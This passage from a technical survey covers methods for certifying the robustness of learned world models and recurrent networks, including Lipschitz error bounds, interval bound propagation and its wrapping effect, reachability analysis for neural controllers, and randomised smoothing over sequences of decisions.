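Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this version for models with random transitions. If the one-step error is at most Δ for every state and action, the error after n steps is at most

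Δ(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)),

where K is the smaller of the model's Lipschitz constant and the world's. The assumption is demanding, because the limit Δ must also hold for states and actions missing from the training data.

Their proof that the bound is tight also shows how a stable model can be inaccurate. Suppose the world multiplies its state s by 0.9 at every step, while the model predicts 0.9s + Δ. Any perturbation of the starting state shrinks towards zero in both. But the world converges to 0 and the model to 10Δ, so a proof that the model is stable would not reveal the error.

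Measuring prediction error in latent space can also hide the problem, because the constant encoder described above makes every future latent state perfectly predictable. Younger adds a training penalty to prevent this kind of collapse and trains the hazard estimate on measured distances.

To get from state errors to errors in predicted return, Asadi and colleagues also assume that the reward has a Lipschitz constant, K_R. For a fixed way of acting, the error in the discounted return is at most

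γ · K_R · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)),

where γ is the factor by which each further step into the future reduces a reward's weight. With γ = 0.95, K = 0.9 and K_R = 1, this is about 131Δ. *On-Policy Model Errors in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) needs a Lipschitz policy as well for its bound on the gap between model and real returns, and that bound can grow exponentially with the horizon.

None of these formulas supplies Δ. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) is one of several attempts to account for model error with statistical guarantees.

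### Why a useful world model cannot simply contract

Forcing L below 1 would make rollouts stable, but it would also erase differences between states that should persist. Suppose a robot stands still in one of two places a metre apart. In a model with L = 0.9, the distance between the two latent states shrinks to at most about 0.5% of its initial value after 50 steps, although the real positions are still a metre apart. To tell them apart, the component that reads the latent state would have to magnify the difference about 200 times, along with any error.

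Song (2026) proves a precise version of this for forecasting in *The Cost of Long Memory*. If every step of a recurrent model contracts by a factor ρ, the influence of an input from j steps ago is at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). With ρ = 0.9 and j = 100, that factor is about 0.00003. In a process whose memory fades like 1/j^1.5, the factor is 0.001, over 30 times as large. Forecasting such a process with ever smaller error requires ρ to approach 1.

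Contraction does little harm when the target process's memory fades at least as fast as the model's. In Song's experiments, a contracting model left 0.0007% of the variance unexplained when the target's memory faded at the same rate as the model's, and 4.5% when it faded more slowly.

Contracting networks cannot reproduce some systems. A network that reproduces a chaotic system must itself be chaotic, as *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics* (2023) points out, so nearby states separate exponentially on average. Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, note that constraints used to keep recurrent networks stable also prevent them from having several stable states. A door that can rest either open or shut is a simple example of a system with more than one stable state.

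Measurements on small trained models are consistent with this. In *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, Bhand and Joshi (2026) added a penalty for inconsistent multi-step predictions and measured how much the distance between pairs of latent states expanded over 20 steps. On videos of moving digits, raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.8 reduced the 95th percentile of expansion from 4.96 to 1.01. On the Pendulum control task it fell from 2.51 to 1.74, and on CartPole it stayed near 3. Expansion by a factor of 3 over 20 steps is only about 5.6% per step, but these figures come from 240 sampled pairs and exclude the worst 5%, so they don't certify a bound on expansion.

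A looser limit on L can still be useful. Asadi and colleagues trained policies inside models with different weight limits, and an intermediate limit gave the best real performance on Cart Pole and Pendulum. *Koopman Dreamer* (2026) instead applies a spectral constraint to the deterministic part of its latent dynamics.

Younger's transition model adds a learned change to the current state, z + g(z, a). If g has a Lipschitz constant of at most c − 1, the whole step has a constant of at most c, where c cannot be below 1. This bound keeps the planner's linear approximations accurate, but a smaller c limits how well the model can fit the data. A bound of this kind could also limit how much perturbations grow over short plans. With c = 1.05, an initial error grows by at most a factor of about 1.6 over 10 steps and 4.3 over 30, the shortest and longest of Younger's planning horizons.

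### Parmar's proposal and experiment

*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) proposes adapting interval bound propagation and randomised smoothing to latent dynamics. The proposal is one sentence long, with no algorithm, theorem or test. Its stated goal is "formal guarantees on encoder output stability", which is only the first row of the table of guarantees. Interval bounds can already provide this for an encoder they can handle. The proposal does not cover the repeated transitions, the decisions or the real system.

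In an experiment on how perturbations travel through a rollout, Parmar used a small recurrent network, a GRU with 64 hidden units and random weights. An attack changed the first observation by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.05 and left all later observations clean. The amplification ratio is the resulting latent error divided by the error in a network without memory that receives a fresh perturbation at the step being measured.

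At the first step, the ratio of the GRU's error to the memoryless network's was 2.26 (0.0578 to 0.0255). It fell to 1.01 at step 2, 0.021 at step 5 and 0.000126 at step 10. A variant with random latent states, closer to Dreamer's design, started at 0.65 and decayed more slowly. A debug checkpoint of DreamerV3 gave 0.026, but this test used made-up observations and a 32 × 32 image patch, so the results for the three models are not directly comparable.

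Parmar calls a perturbation "trajectory-persistent" if the ratio is much greater than 1 after the first step, and presents the results as support for this kind of attack. The attack did not meet that definition in any of the three systems. Parmar argues that the early steps still matter because planners use them, but over 30 steps the attack changed the total reward of about −0.51 by only 0.0009.

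The rapid decay is not evidence of robustness either. Between steps 5 and 10, the ratio fell by almost two thirds per step, as expected from the bound with L below 1. The GRU had small random weights and was not trained on any environment, and a model that loses information this quickly could not track one for long. Parmar also warns against extrapolating from the GRU to full world models. The experiment therefore does not show how perturbations grow in a trained model, or whether interval bounds or smoothing could certify one.

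### Attacks on trained agents

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked four trained agents from the Dreamer family on 20 simulated tasks, half robot-arm manipulation and half general control. The attacks altered the camera images within an ℓ∞ limit. One attack targeted the dynamics by increasing the difference between the latent state the transition model predicts and the one the agent infers from the new image.

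The benchmark's score averages performance over a range of perturbation sizes and has a maximum of 1. On the control tasks, the standard Dreamer agent scored 0.804 under random noise and 0.402 under the dynamics attack. On the robot-arm tasks, the scores were 0.916 and 0.548.

The dynamics attack was the most damaging of five attacks for only 4 of the 80 combinations of agent and task. Attacks that lowered the agent's estimate of future reward were the most damaging for 32, and attacks that made its choice of action more random were the most damaging for 28. A certificate for the transition model alone would therefore not cover the agent's reward estimate or its choice of action, which the most damaging attacks usually targeted.

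The next table shows how the timing of the dynamics attack affected scores on four control tasks. The perturbation limits went up to 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is nearly four times the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255.

| Frames changed | Dreamer | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE | Dreamer-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with random noise | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.872 | 0.864 |
| All | 0.585 | 0.607 | 0.513 | 0.505 |
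| First half | 0.748 | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Second half | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.803 | 0.783 |
| Every second frame | 0.803 | 0.804 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.950 | 0.959 | 0.925 | 0.926 |

Attacking the first half of an episode did more damage than attacking the second half. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that remain in the agent's latent memory after the attack stops. But early mistakes also change the physical situation, since a fallen pole stays down even if the agent's latent state recovers at once. The scores don't show how much each effect contributed.

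Attacking only every fourth frame did little harm, which suggests that clean images help correct the latent state. An imagined rollout gets no such corrections because the model receives no new images until the agent acts. The benchmark therefore tests an agent that keeps observing, and does not measure how much an error grows over a long imagined rollout.

Input filters such as JPEG compression recovered some of the lost performance, but less when the attacker accounted for the filter. Zhang and colleagues do not regard these filters as certification. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues) protects agents from sensor noise by rejecting images that are abnormal under the world model. With a single camera, the agent then relies on its prediction of the next state, so errors can accumulate until it accepts another image.

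## Interval bounds carried through repeated steps

Interval bounds on a model's states can grow without limit even when the model brings those states closer together at every step. This happens because of the wrapping effect. Each step may rotate or skew the set of possible states, and IBP then encloses the result in a new axis-aligned box. The next step propagates the whole box, including corners that contain no possible states.

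### A map that shrinks while its box grows

Xie and Alanwar adapt an example from Ramon Moore's work on interval arithmetic. A state h with two coordinates starts at zero and follows

hₜ = U hₜ₋₁ + b xₜ, with U = 0.6 · [[1, 1], [−1, 1]] and b = (½, ½),

where each input xₜ can be anything between −ε and ε. U turns a vector by 45° and shortens it to 0.85 of its length. Old inputs therefore fade, and no reachable state is farther than 4.7ε from the origin.

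An upright box around a square turned by 45° is √2 times as wide as the square. The square has also shrunk to 0.85 of its size, so the box grows by a factor of 0.85 × 1.41 = 1.2. The affine rule for IBP gives the same number. Every entry of |U| is 0.6, so a radius of r in both coordinates becomes 1.2r, and the new input adds 0.5ε. After t steps, the radius is

2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1).

The table compares it with the longer side of the smallest box that contains every reachable state.

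| Steps | IBP radius | Smallest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.5ε |
| 3 | 1.8ε | 1.5ε |
| 10 | 13ε | 2.5ε |
| 20 | 93ε | 2.9ε |
| 50 | about 22,700ε | 3.0ε |

An input from s steps ago affects the state through |Uˢb|, where positive and negative terms can cancel, but IBP uses |U|ˢ|b|, which ignores this cancellation. IBP bounds on deep linear networks lose precision in the same way. Xie and Alanwar prove that, for fixed transition matrices, enclosing the state in a box at every step adds no error when the matrices are diagonal or have no negative entries.

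### Mamba and minGRU: boxes that do not wrap

Mamba is a sequence model that reads text of any length with a fixed-size state, and minGRU is a simplified version of the GRU. Both update each coordinate of the state separately:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + uₜ, with 0 ≤ aₜ < 1.

A layer computes the decay aₜ and the injection uₜ from its recent inputs, not from its own state h. The update scales each coordinate without rotating the state, so an axis-aligned box remains axis-aligned. Once the ranges of aₜ and uₜ are known at every step, the recurrence does not loosen the bounds further.

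Those ranges can themselves be loose. Suppose a minGRU channel updates h to (1 − z)h + z, where z lies between 0.1 and 0.2. If h starts at 1, it stays at 1. IBP treats 1 − z and z as independent, with ranges [0.8, 0.9] and [0.1, 0.2], so its box grows with each step towards [0.5, 2].

To measure the effect of context length, Xie and Alanwar trained small classifiers, with two layers of width 64, on film reviews and placed up to 4,096 tokens of neutral licence text before each review. They compared the margin lost by IBP with the loss expected from the network's true sensitivity to small changes. On ten models with ordinary training, the median ratio of the first to the second ranged from 508 to 178,000, so the bounds were extremely loose. But lengthening the context from 256 to 4,096 tokens changed the ratio by a factor of only 0.69 to 1.06. Certified training reduced the ratio to about 2.

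### Complex-valued layers: disks instead of boxes

Some state-space models, including the original version of S4D, multiply each part of their state by a complex number λ. This scales the part by |λ| and turns it by an angle θ. A box around it grows at every step by a factor of

|λ|(|cos θ| + |sin θ|).

With |λ| = 0.99, a turn of only 1° per step is enough to make the box diverge.

A disk keeps its shape when it turns. At each step its radius shrinks by a factor of |λ| and then grows by the size of the new input, so it stays bounded. Xie and Alanwar prove that, after any number of steps, the radius is at most π/2 times the distance from the disk's centre to the farthest reachable state. In the two-coordinate example, the radius approaches 4.67ε and the distance to the farthest state approaches 3.26ε, a ratio of 1.43.

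The theorem requires λ to be independent of the input. If λ can vary, no constant limits the loss. Even for a fixed λ, the factor π/2 applies to the farthest state in any direction, but a certificate may depend on one direction in which the reachable set is much narrower.

The difference also appeared in two trained models. With boxes, the average looseness ratio was 4.8 × 10⁶⁵ before any neutral text was added, and the bounds overflowed on almost every review once the context reached 1,024 tokens. With disks, the ratio stayed between 5,200 and 6,200 at every length. At a perturbation of 10⁻⁸ in each embedding coordinate, disks certified 89% and 93.5% of reviews for the two models in the limit of an infinitely long context. A perturbation this small tests how the bounds spread, but it is far smaller than a realistic attack would need.

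### LSTMs and GRUs: boxes that expand around a contracting cell

In an LSTM or a GRU, the gates that control what the cell keeps depend on its previous state, and the recurrent weights that mix the state's coordinates include both positive and negative values. Xie and Alanwar construct an LSTM with two hidden units, and its reachable states stay within a distance proportional to the input perturbation ε. But for every ε above zero, its IBP box eventually becomes at least 0.94 wide. A smaller ε only delays this, because the number of steps to reach half that width grows like log(1/ε).

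Their trained LSTMs and GRUs behaved similarly. On the median review, small differences between states shrank along the text, while the interval bounds grew by a factor of about 1.2 to 2.3 per token. When the perturbed token was 16 tokens before the end of the text, the median radius that IBP could certify was at most 0.012% of the radius for the last token, and at 128 tokens IBP certified nothing.

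Zonotopes did better because they keep relations between coordinates. With up to 2,048 generators, they certified a tenth of the last-token radius on most reviews at a distance of 128 tokens for GRUs and 512 for LSTMs. At 1,024 tokens, they did so on no GRU reviews and on 14% to 58.5% of LSTM reviews, well short of the predicted 80%. Xie and Alanwar fixed their predictions before the main runs and report every failure.

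### A certificate for contexts of any length

Earlier verifiers for recurrent networks, such as POPQORN and Cert-RNN, unroll the network into one layer per time step, so they need more computation for longer inputs. Another approach looks for invariants, conditions that every step preserves, but only up to a horizon chosen in advance. Xie and Alanwar avoid both limits for Mamba, minGRU and a real-valued version of S4D by finding a box that further steps cannot enlarge.

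Write the range of a as a centre a_c and a radius a_r, with upper end a_hi, and write the range of u as u_c and u_r. The box for a single channel converges to the centre and radius

c* = u_c/(1 − a_c) and r* = (a_r|c*| + u_r)/(1 − a_hi).

A state that starts in this box stays there for every allowed input. The earlier minGRU channel has c* = 1 and r* = 1, which gives the box [0, 2]. This is slightly wider than the earlier [0.5, 2] because the formula adds two errors that cannot both reach their maximum.

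The verifier treats a context made of one repeated passage the same way, except that it combines all the passage's steps into a single map. The perturbation may differ in each repetition. In a network with several layers, the final boxes of one layer become the inputs to the next.

This fixed point covers only the limit of infinitely many repetitions. To cover every finite number too, Xie and Alanwar compute a larger box that encloses the paths from both 0 and c*. The centre starts at 0 and moves towards c* without passing it, so this box contains the state after any number of repetitions. The computation needs a fixed number of passes over the repeated text and one over the review, and took between 0.1 and 0.65 seconds per review.

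Certification succeeds much less often with the larger box. At a perturbation of 10⁻⁸, the infinite-context certificate succeeded on 84% to 93.5% of reviews for the ordinarily trained models, while the certificate for every number of repetitions succeeded on at most 0.5%.

### Why training on finite text misses slow channels

In Mamba and minGRU, the factor that makes a channel forget slowly also makes it take in new information slowly. Consider a channel with

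hₜ = a·hₜ₋₁ + (1 − a)gₜ,

where gₜ may be anything between −1 and 1. Its box has radius 1 − aᴸ after L tokens. If a = 0.99, the radius is 0.99 after 512 tokens. If a = 0.9999, it is only 0.05. In both cases the radius approaches 1 as the context grows.

Certified training on 512-token reviews can therefore lower the worst-case loss by slowing a channel down, but this leaves the infinite-context bound as wide as before. Xie and Alanwar found this in their first training study, where Mamba and minGRU models trained with standard IBP lost their infinite-context certificates. Most of the excess width came from channels with timescales longer than the 512-token reviews.

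Their second study tested two remedies. One includes the larger box, which covers any number of repetitions, in the training loss. The other caps each channel's time constant, which is roughly the number of tokens over which the channel retains information. The perturbations can replace each word with any of up to eight similar words.

With both remedies and a cap of 512 tokens, minGRU reached 83.7% clean accuracy. Its certificates held for every number of repetitions on 72.2% of reviews, only 2.8 points below the figure for reviews with no added context. Mamba kept 99% of its certificates, but its clean accuracy fell below the preset minimum of 78% in two of three training runs. A gentler training schedule with neither remedy preserved 78.5% of Mamba's certificates in the infinite limit, so the schedule partly caused the earlier failure.

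Xie and Alanwar also found that after a further 4,096 neutral words, they could detect no trace of the review in the capped models' state. Song described this loss of information as a drawback of contraction, and it makes certificates over long contexts easier to obtain. On a separate memory task, only a cap at twice the required memory span kept the certificates and stayed within five points of standard IBP training on memory performance.

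A related certificate covers every text made from a chosen set of words. For a single repeated neutral word, it succeeded on 85.5% of reviews with Mamba and 75.7% with minGRU. It succeeded on no reviews with sets of 8 or 64 words.

### Embedding systems for control loops

The wrapping effect arises in control engineering when a neural network repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and chooses an action. Engineers try to enclose the reachable set at each moment and show that it excludes unsafe states, such as a collision with an obstacle.

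*Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) uses mixed monotonicity, which separates the parts of the dynamics that rise with the state from those that fall. It writes the dynamics f as a function F(x, x̂) that equals f when x = x̂, rises with the other coordinates of x and falls with x̂. The lower corner of the box then follows F(lower, upper), and the upper corner follows F(upper, lower). These equations form an embedding system with twice as many states as the original. Simulating it once gives a box that contains every trajectory.

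The method is fast but does not remove wrapping. For the rotating map above, the discrete-time version of F is the same calculation as IBP, so the box still grows by 1.2 per step.

Interval bounds can also fail to capture the stabilising effect of a controller, as separate Lipschitz constants did in the earlier one-dimensional example. To avoid this in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) bound the controller with linear functions and add these to the linear part of the dynamics before separating rising from falling terms. For linear systems, they prove that the resulting box is never larger. On a nonlinear vehicle model, the box was tighter at first but became looser over longer horizons. Their tool also failed on several standard benchmarks with long horizons because too much error built up.

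### Splitting the box

Splitting the starting box, as branch and bound does, also reduces wrapping, because smaller boxes have smaller empty corners. For a linear map, however, splitting does not change the growth rate. In the rotating example, where the box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, halving every side offsets only about four steps of growth and does not reduce the effect of new disturbances. In a neural network, smaller boxes also give tighter bounds on the activation functions.

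The amount of computation grows quickly with dimension, because halving all n sides of a box produces 2ⁿ boxes. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, reduce it by splitting only when and where a box is about to become too wide. Their algorithm follows each box for a fraction of a control step, estimates its final width, and goes back to split it if that width is too large. The new pieces can reuse the neural network bounds already computed for the larger box, which avoids repeating the most computationally intensive part.

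They also prove an upper limit on the error. The part due to the initial box grows at most like eᶜᵗ, where c is the contraction rate of the embedding system. If c is negative, this part shrinks towards zero. But c is not always negative when the physical system is contracting, as the rotating example shows.

On a vehicle model with four state variables, adaptive splitting gave a final volume of 0.787 in 3.3 seconds, while splitting the initial box uniformly gave 0.803 in 4.3 seconds.

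### Zonotopes and Taylor models

A zonotope represents the rotating example exactly, but each new input adds a generator. Practical tools therefore merge generators over a long rollout to keep their number within a fixed limit, which introduces some error. In Xie and Alanwar's tests on Mamba and S4D, one zonotope bound over 512 tokens took as much computation as 34 to 110 box bounds.

A Taylor model describes a set with a polynomial and a small interval that contains the remaining error. *ReachNN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2019) uses Taylor models to bound the states that a physical system can reach under a neural network controller. At each control step, it approximates the network by a polynomial over the current set of states and bounds the approximation error. Substituting one polynomial into another preserves much of the dependence on the initial state, which plain intervals discard.

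The number of terms limits this approach. A full quadratic polynomial has 66 coefficients in 10 variables and 131,841 in 512 variables, and each state coordinate needs its own polynomial. ReachNN's polynomials also require evaluating the network at every point of a grid. A quadratic approximation with 10 inputs needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, evaluations.

### Bounding several steps together

Wrapping occurs each time a verifier boxes the state, so one remedy is to box it less often. Two steps of the rotating map turn a square by 90° and shrink it to 0.72 of its size, so a box drawn only after every second step shrinks too.

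CROWN can carry bounds much further than IBP by treating the whole unrolled rollout as one deep network and tracing the bounds back to the initial state. On Xie and Alanwar's GRUs and LSTMs, IBP certified nothing when the perturbed token was 64 tokens from the end. At that distance, CROWN still certified at least a tenth of the radius it certified when the last token was perturbed, on all 20 reviews tested for each model. Each bound took 160 to 181 seconds on four processor threads.

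In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) compared joint and step-by-step bounds on a randomly initialised dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units. Over ten steps, applying CROWN to all the steps jointly gave slightly tighter bounds, but their step-by-step method was about 100 times as fast.

Their method stays tight because it does not reduce the state to a box between steps. It uses a simple kind of Taylor model,

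c + Az + I,

where z describes the initial uncertainty, A is a matrix and I is an interval for the remaining error. CROWN bounds each neural component in the same form, so the matrix can record how the initial uncertainty cancels or combines over several steps. The memory needed grows with the square of the state dimension, and all the operations run in parallel on a GPU.

The table shows what these methods have handled in control loops.

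| Method | System | Simulated time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding system, controller bounded separately | 50 vehicles, 200 states | 1.5 s (120 steps) | 2.4 s |
| Embedding system, controller and dynamics combined | 50 vehicles, 200 states | 1.5 s (120 steps) | 46 s |
| Taylor models (POLAR) | 50 vehicles, 200 states | 1.5 s | 4,256 s |
| Adaptive splitting | one vehicle, 4 states | 1.25 s (5 control steps) | 1.2 to 3.3 s |
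| Shen and Chou's method | 6 quadrotors, 72 states | 2 s (100 steps) | 0.2 s |

The 200-state result is less general than it looks, because the vehicles follow simple known equations and only the leader uses a neural network, which takes four numbers as input. Each of the other vehicles uses an ordinary formula to follow the one in front. The POLAR test also left out the disturbances. JuliaReach, another established tool, failed on this task from 80 states upwards.

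Shen and Chou's bounds on the quadrotors' positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as the range found by sampling 100,000 trajectories. The bounds were looser for a robot arm with 40 state variables. The certified horizontal range of its tip was 0.84, compared with 0.48 from sampling, and splitting the initial set into 512 pieces reduced the certified range only to 0.74. Sampling can miss extreme states, so the true range may be somewhat wider than 0.48.

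Long horizons remain difficult. On a quadrotor task, Shen and Chou extended the rollout to five times the original horizon. For a learned discrete-time model, the median ratio of certified to sampled volume rose only from 1.3 to 1.9. For a neural controller acting in continuous time, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, excluding the 42% of runs in which the bounds became infinite. Splitting the three orientation angles lowered the ratio to 6.2 and the share of runs with infinite bounds to 24%.

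Because the bounds are differentiable, Shen and Chou can also penalise large reachable sets during training. This made the learned models much easier to bound but slightly less accurate. With such a model, a planner for a real robot arm could recompute its plan and reachable sets about ten times a second. The guarantees apply to the learned model's predictions and do not cover its errors in predicting the real arm's behaviour.

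### What this implies for recurrent world models

None of these experiments used a latent world model, so applying their results to one is inference. Dreamer updates its deterministic memory with a GRU, the type of cell on which interval bounds did worst. If the bounds expanded by 1.2 to 2.3 times per step, as they did on the film reviews, a 15-step rollout would widen the initial intervals by a factor of between about 11 and 300,000. Training for tight bounds could reduce this growth, but would probably weaken the model's memory somewhat.

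Wrapping gets worse as the number of latent dimensions grows. A dense random rotation in 512 dimensions makes an upright box about 18 times as wide. Even if each step also shrank every distance by 10%, the box would grow about 16-fold per step and more than a trillion-fold in ten steps, while the true differences fell to 35% of their original size. Bounding 30 such steps together would guarantee that the box shrinks. If each step shrank distances by only 1%, the guarantee would require bounding 311 steps together.

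Replacing the GRU with Mamba would not automatically solve the problem. Boxes track Mamba's state well because its decay and injection do not depend on that state. In an imagined rollout, however, the model's inputs are its previous prediction and an action the policy chose from that prediction. Both inputs depend on the state, so the theorem no longer applies to the whole loop.

Tighter methods would take a lot of computation. Halving every side of a 512-dimensional box would produce 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, pieces, so the box could be split only along a few important directions. If CROWN's running time grows as it usually does, scaling the GRU result from width 64 to 512 gives an estimate of about a day for 64 steps on the same processor, or well over an hour for 15. A GPU would shorten this considerably.

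Shen and Chou's representation looks more practical for short rollouts, because a 512 × 512 matrix fits easily in memory. Its precision on a trained latent model is unknown, and it would need a way to handle Dreamer's randomly sampled latent variables. For longer rollouts, Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any description of fixed size can follow a gated cell indefinitely without losing precision.

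## Randomised smoothing over a sequence of decisions

Ordinary randomised smoothing takes a majority vote over the classes predicted for noisy copies of an input, and it assumes that the perturbation does not depend on the noise. A latent rollout has no classes to vote on, and voting on the latent states themselves would not work because two noisy copies of an image almost never produce exactly the same one. The assumption about noise also fails when an agent keeps observing, because an attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing how the agent reacted to earlier ones, which makes later perturbations depend on noise the agent has already drawn.

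### Smoothing a vector

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the vote with the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. The average of the outputs could also replace the vote, but one extreme output can shift it a long way. Moving an output that is already outside the ball farther away does not change the centre.

Suppose an attacker can move the input x by an ℓ2 distance of at most ε, and that a ball of radius R around the centre would still contain more than half of the noisy outputs after any such move. The centre then moves by at most 2R. At the altered input x′, the old ball contains more than half of the outputs, so the new ball, which is the smallest containing at least half, has a radius of at most R. The two shares add up to more than 100%, so at least one output lies in both balls. That output is within R of both centres, so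 the centres are at most 2R apart.

The single-input smoothing theorem determines R. For a ball of radius R to keep a majority of the outputs after the attack, it must contain about 87% of them beforehand if ε = σ, or 98% if ε = 2σ, including a small margin for estimation. Finding the smallest ball exactly can take too much computation, so the procedure uses the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others as the centre. This loosens the bound from 2R to 3R. For example, if 87% of the noisy latent vectors lie within 0.1 of the chosen one, an attack with ε = σ can move the smoothed latent vector by at most 0.3, before allowing for sampling error.

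The standard settings use 10,000 noisy runs to find the centre and a million to certify it. Each input took one to three minutes on one GPU. Kumar and Goldstein also tested a face detector, which outputs a rectangle, using 15,000 runs per image. For ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.5 and σ set to half the perturbation size, the median certificate guaranteed that the rectangle for the attacked image would overlap the original one by at least 80%. Their other main tests were on generated and reconstructed images.

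Center smoothing could in principle certify an imagined rollout, although the paper that introduced it does not include this experiment. If the model receives only one observation, the whole list of latent states is a single function of that observation. The distance between two rollouts can be defined as the largest gap between them at any step. A certificate would then bound how far the rollout can move, and computing it would not require a Lipschitz constant for each step. But it would require many thousands of rollouts and apply to the central rollout, not to the one the agent normally computes. It would also be weak wherever noise changes a decision. If half of the noisy rollouts turn left and half turn right, a ball containing 87% of them has to cover both.

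### Adding the noise behind the encoder

In *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, Zeng, Su and Huang (2021) add noise to a latent vector to save time. They split a classifier into an encoder, which runs once per image, and a second part, which runs on many noisy copies of the encoder's output. The final output is still a class, so the usual vote gives a certified radius R_z around the latent vector.

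An attacker changes the image, however, and the encoder may amplify the change. If its Lipschitz constant is L, an image perturbation of length r moves the latent vector by at most L · r, so the certified radius for the image is

R_z / L.

With R_z = 1 and L = 10, the certified radius at the encoder's input is only 0.1. Upper bounds on L that are quick to compute are usually far too high for an ordinary deep encoder, so Zeng and colleagues build their encoder from layers that never increase distances. Its convolutions are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector, and its activation function sorts values within small groups instead of setting some to zero.

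This guarantees that L is at most 1 with no extra computation. The bound of 1 is a convenience, since multiplying both the latent vector and the noise by 10 would give the same certificate. But L has to be known, and the encoder should not stretch one direction much more than the rest, because dividing by L reduces the certified radius in every direction by the factor needed for the most stretched one.

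The table compares the two places to add noise on CIFAR-10.

| σ | Noise added to | Average certified radius | Accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | image | 0.472 | 80.8% | 11.2 s |
| 0.25 | latent vector | 0.444 | 77.6% | 7.9 s |
| 0.5 | image | 0.564 | 68.2% | 12.7 s |
| 0.5 | latent vector | 0.533 | 66.7% | 7.8 s |
| 1 | image | 0.532 | 49.4% | 13.0 s |
| 1 | latent vector | 0.524 | 50.7% | 8.0 s |

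On ImageNet, the time fell from about 92 to 48 seconds per image, and the average radius shrank by 9% to 19%. The savings come from running fewer layers on each noisy copy. Smaller noise vectors cannot explain the savings, because the latent vector in the CIFAR-10 test had over ten times as many values as the image. Moving the split deeper cut the time to about 6 seconds, but accuracy without noise fell to 79.4%, compared with 93.2% for the ordinary network. Zeng and colleagues suggest that orthogonal layers are harder to train and limit what the network can express.

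The majority vote in randomised smoothing certifies the class, not the latent vector. But an encoder with a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1 guarantees a stable encoding without noise.

### Certifying the outcome of an episode

*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) avoids the problem of vector outputs by certifying a yes-or-no question about a whole episode, such as whether the agent wins a game. At each step, the agent adds new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to its observation before choosing an action. It runs the policy only once per step because it does not take a vote.

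The attacker adds a perturbation vₜ to the observation at step t, and may choose it using everything that has happened so far, including the noise from earlier steps. The only limit is a budget for the whole episode:

√(‖v₁‖² + ‖v₂‖² + … + ‖v_T‖²) ≤ B.

If the agent succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks, it succeeds under any such attack with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

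This is the formula for a single input, with the budget B in place of the size of one perturbation.

The earlier proof assumes that an attack shifts the whole noise cloud by the same vector, so it does not carry over directly to a sequence of decisions. In a two-step episode, an attacker could push the second observation up if the first noise value was positive and down if it was negative. This pulls the two halves of the cloud apart, so the result is not a shifted copy of the original.

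Kumar and colleagues first show that an attacker gains nothing from random choices, since at least one of the possible choices does as much damage as their average. They then work backwards from the end of the episode. Once everything before a given step is fixed, the remaining perturbation is a fixed shift of the noise distribution. In the worst case, the successful outcomes form a half-space whose probability depends on the size of the shift but not its direction. They can therefore move the last step's share of the perturbation budget to the step before without changing the worst-case probability. Repeating this leaves an attack that uses the entire budget on the first coordinate of the first observation. Because this attack does not adapt to what happens during the episode, the ordinary Neyman–Pearson lemma applies.

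The density ratio from the single-input proof gives a more intuitive explanation. Each step adds a normally distributed amount with variance ‖vₜ‖²/σ² to the logarithm of this ratio. The attacker can choose during the episode how to divide the variance between steps, but using the full budget always gives a total variance of B²/σ². The ratio therefore has the same distribution as under a fixed attack.

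Attacking only the first observation is the worst case over all combinations of agent and environment with the same success rate, though it is not the best strategy against every agent. Kumar and colleagues give a one-step game that reaches the bound exactly, in which the agent earns a reward only if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is below a threshold. The success rate alone therefore cannot give a better guarantee.

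### From success rates to average reward

Many tasks have a graded score. For these, the certifier can apply the bound to the probability of reaching each possible score and add up the results, weighting each by the points gained over the previous score. Suppose an agent scores 0, 100 or 200, reaching at least 100 in 90% of episodes and 200 in 50%. Its average score is 90 + 50 = 140. With B/σ = 0.5, the two probabilities under attack are still at least 78% and 31%, so the average is at least 109.

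The tests used Cartpole, Mountain Car, and the Atari games Freeway and Pong, with Pong shortened to a single goal. Each certificate used 10,000 episodes, which takes over an hour for the shortened Pong at about 0.4 seconds per episode. On Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward unprotected agents earned under an actual attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed, but this may be because the attack was weak.

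### Why long episodes lose the guarantee

If an attacker can change every observation by up to δ, the budget needed to cover an episode of T steps is B = δ√T. The table shows what happens to an agent with a 99% success rate, σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

| Steps | Budget B | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 77% |
| 25 | 0.50 | 43% |
| 50 | 0.71 | 11% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.4% |

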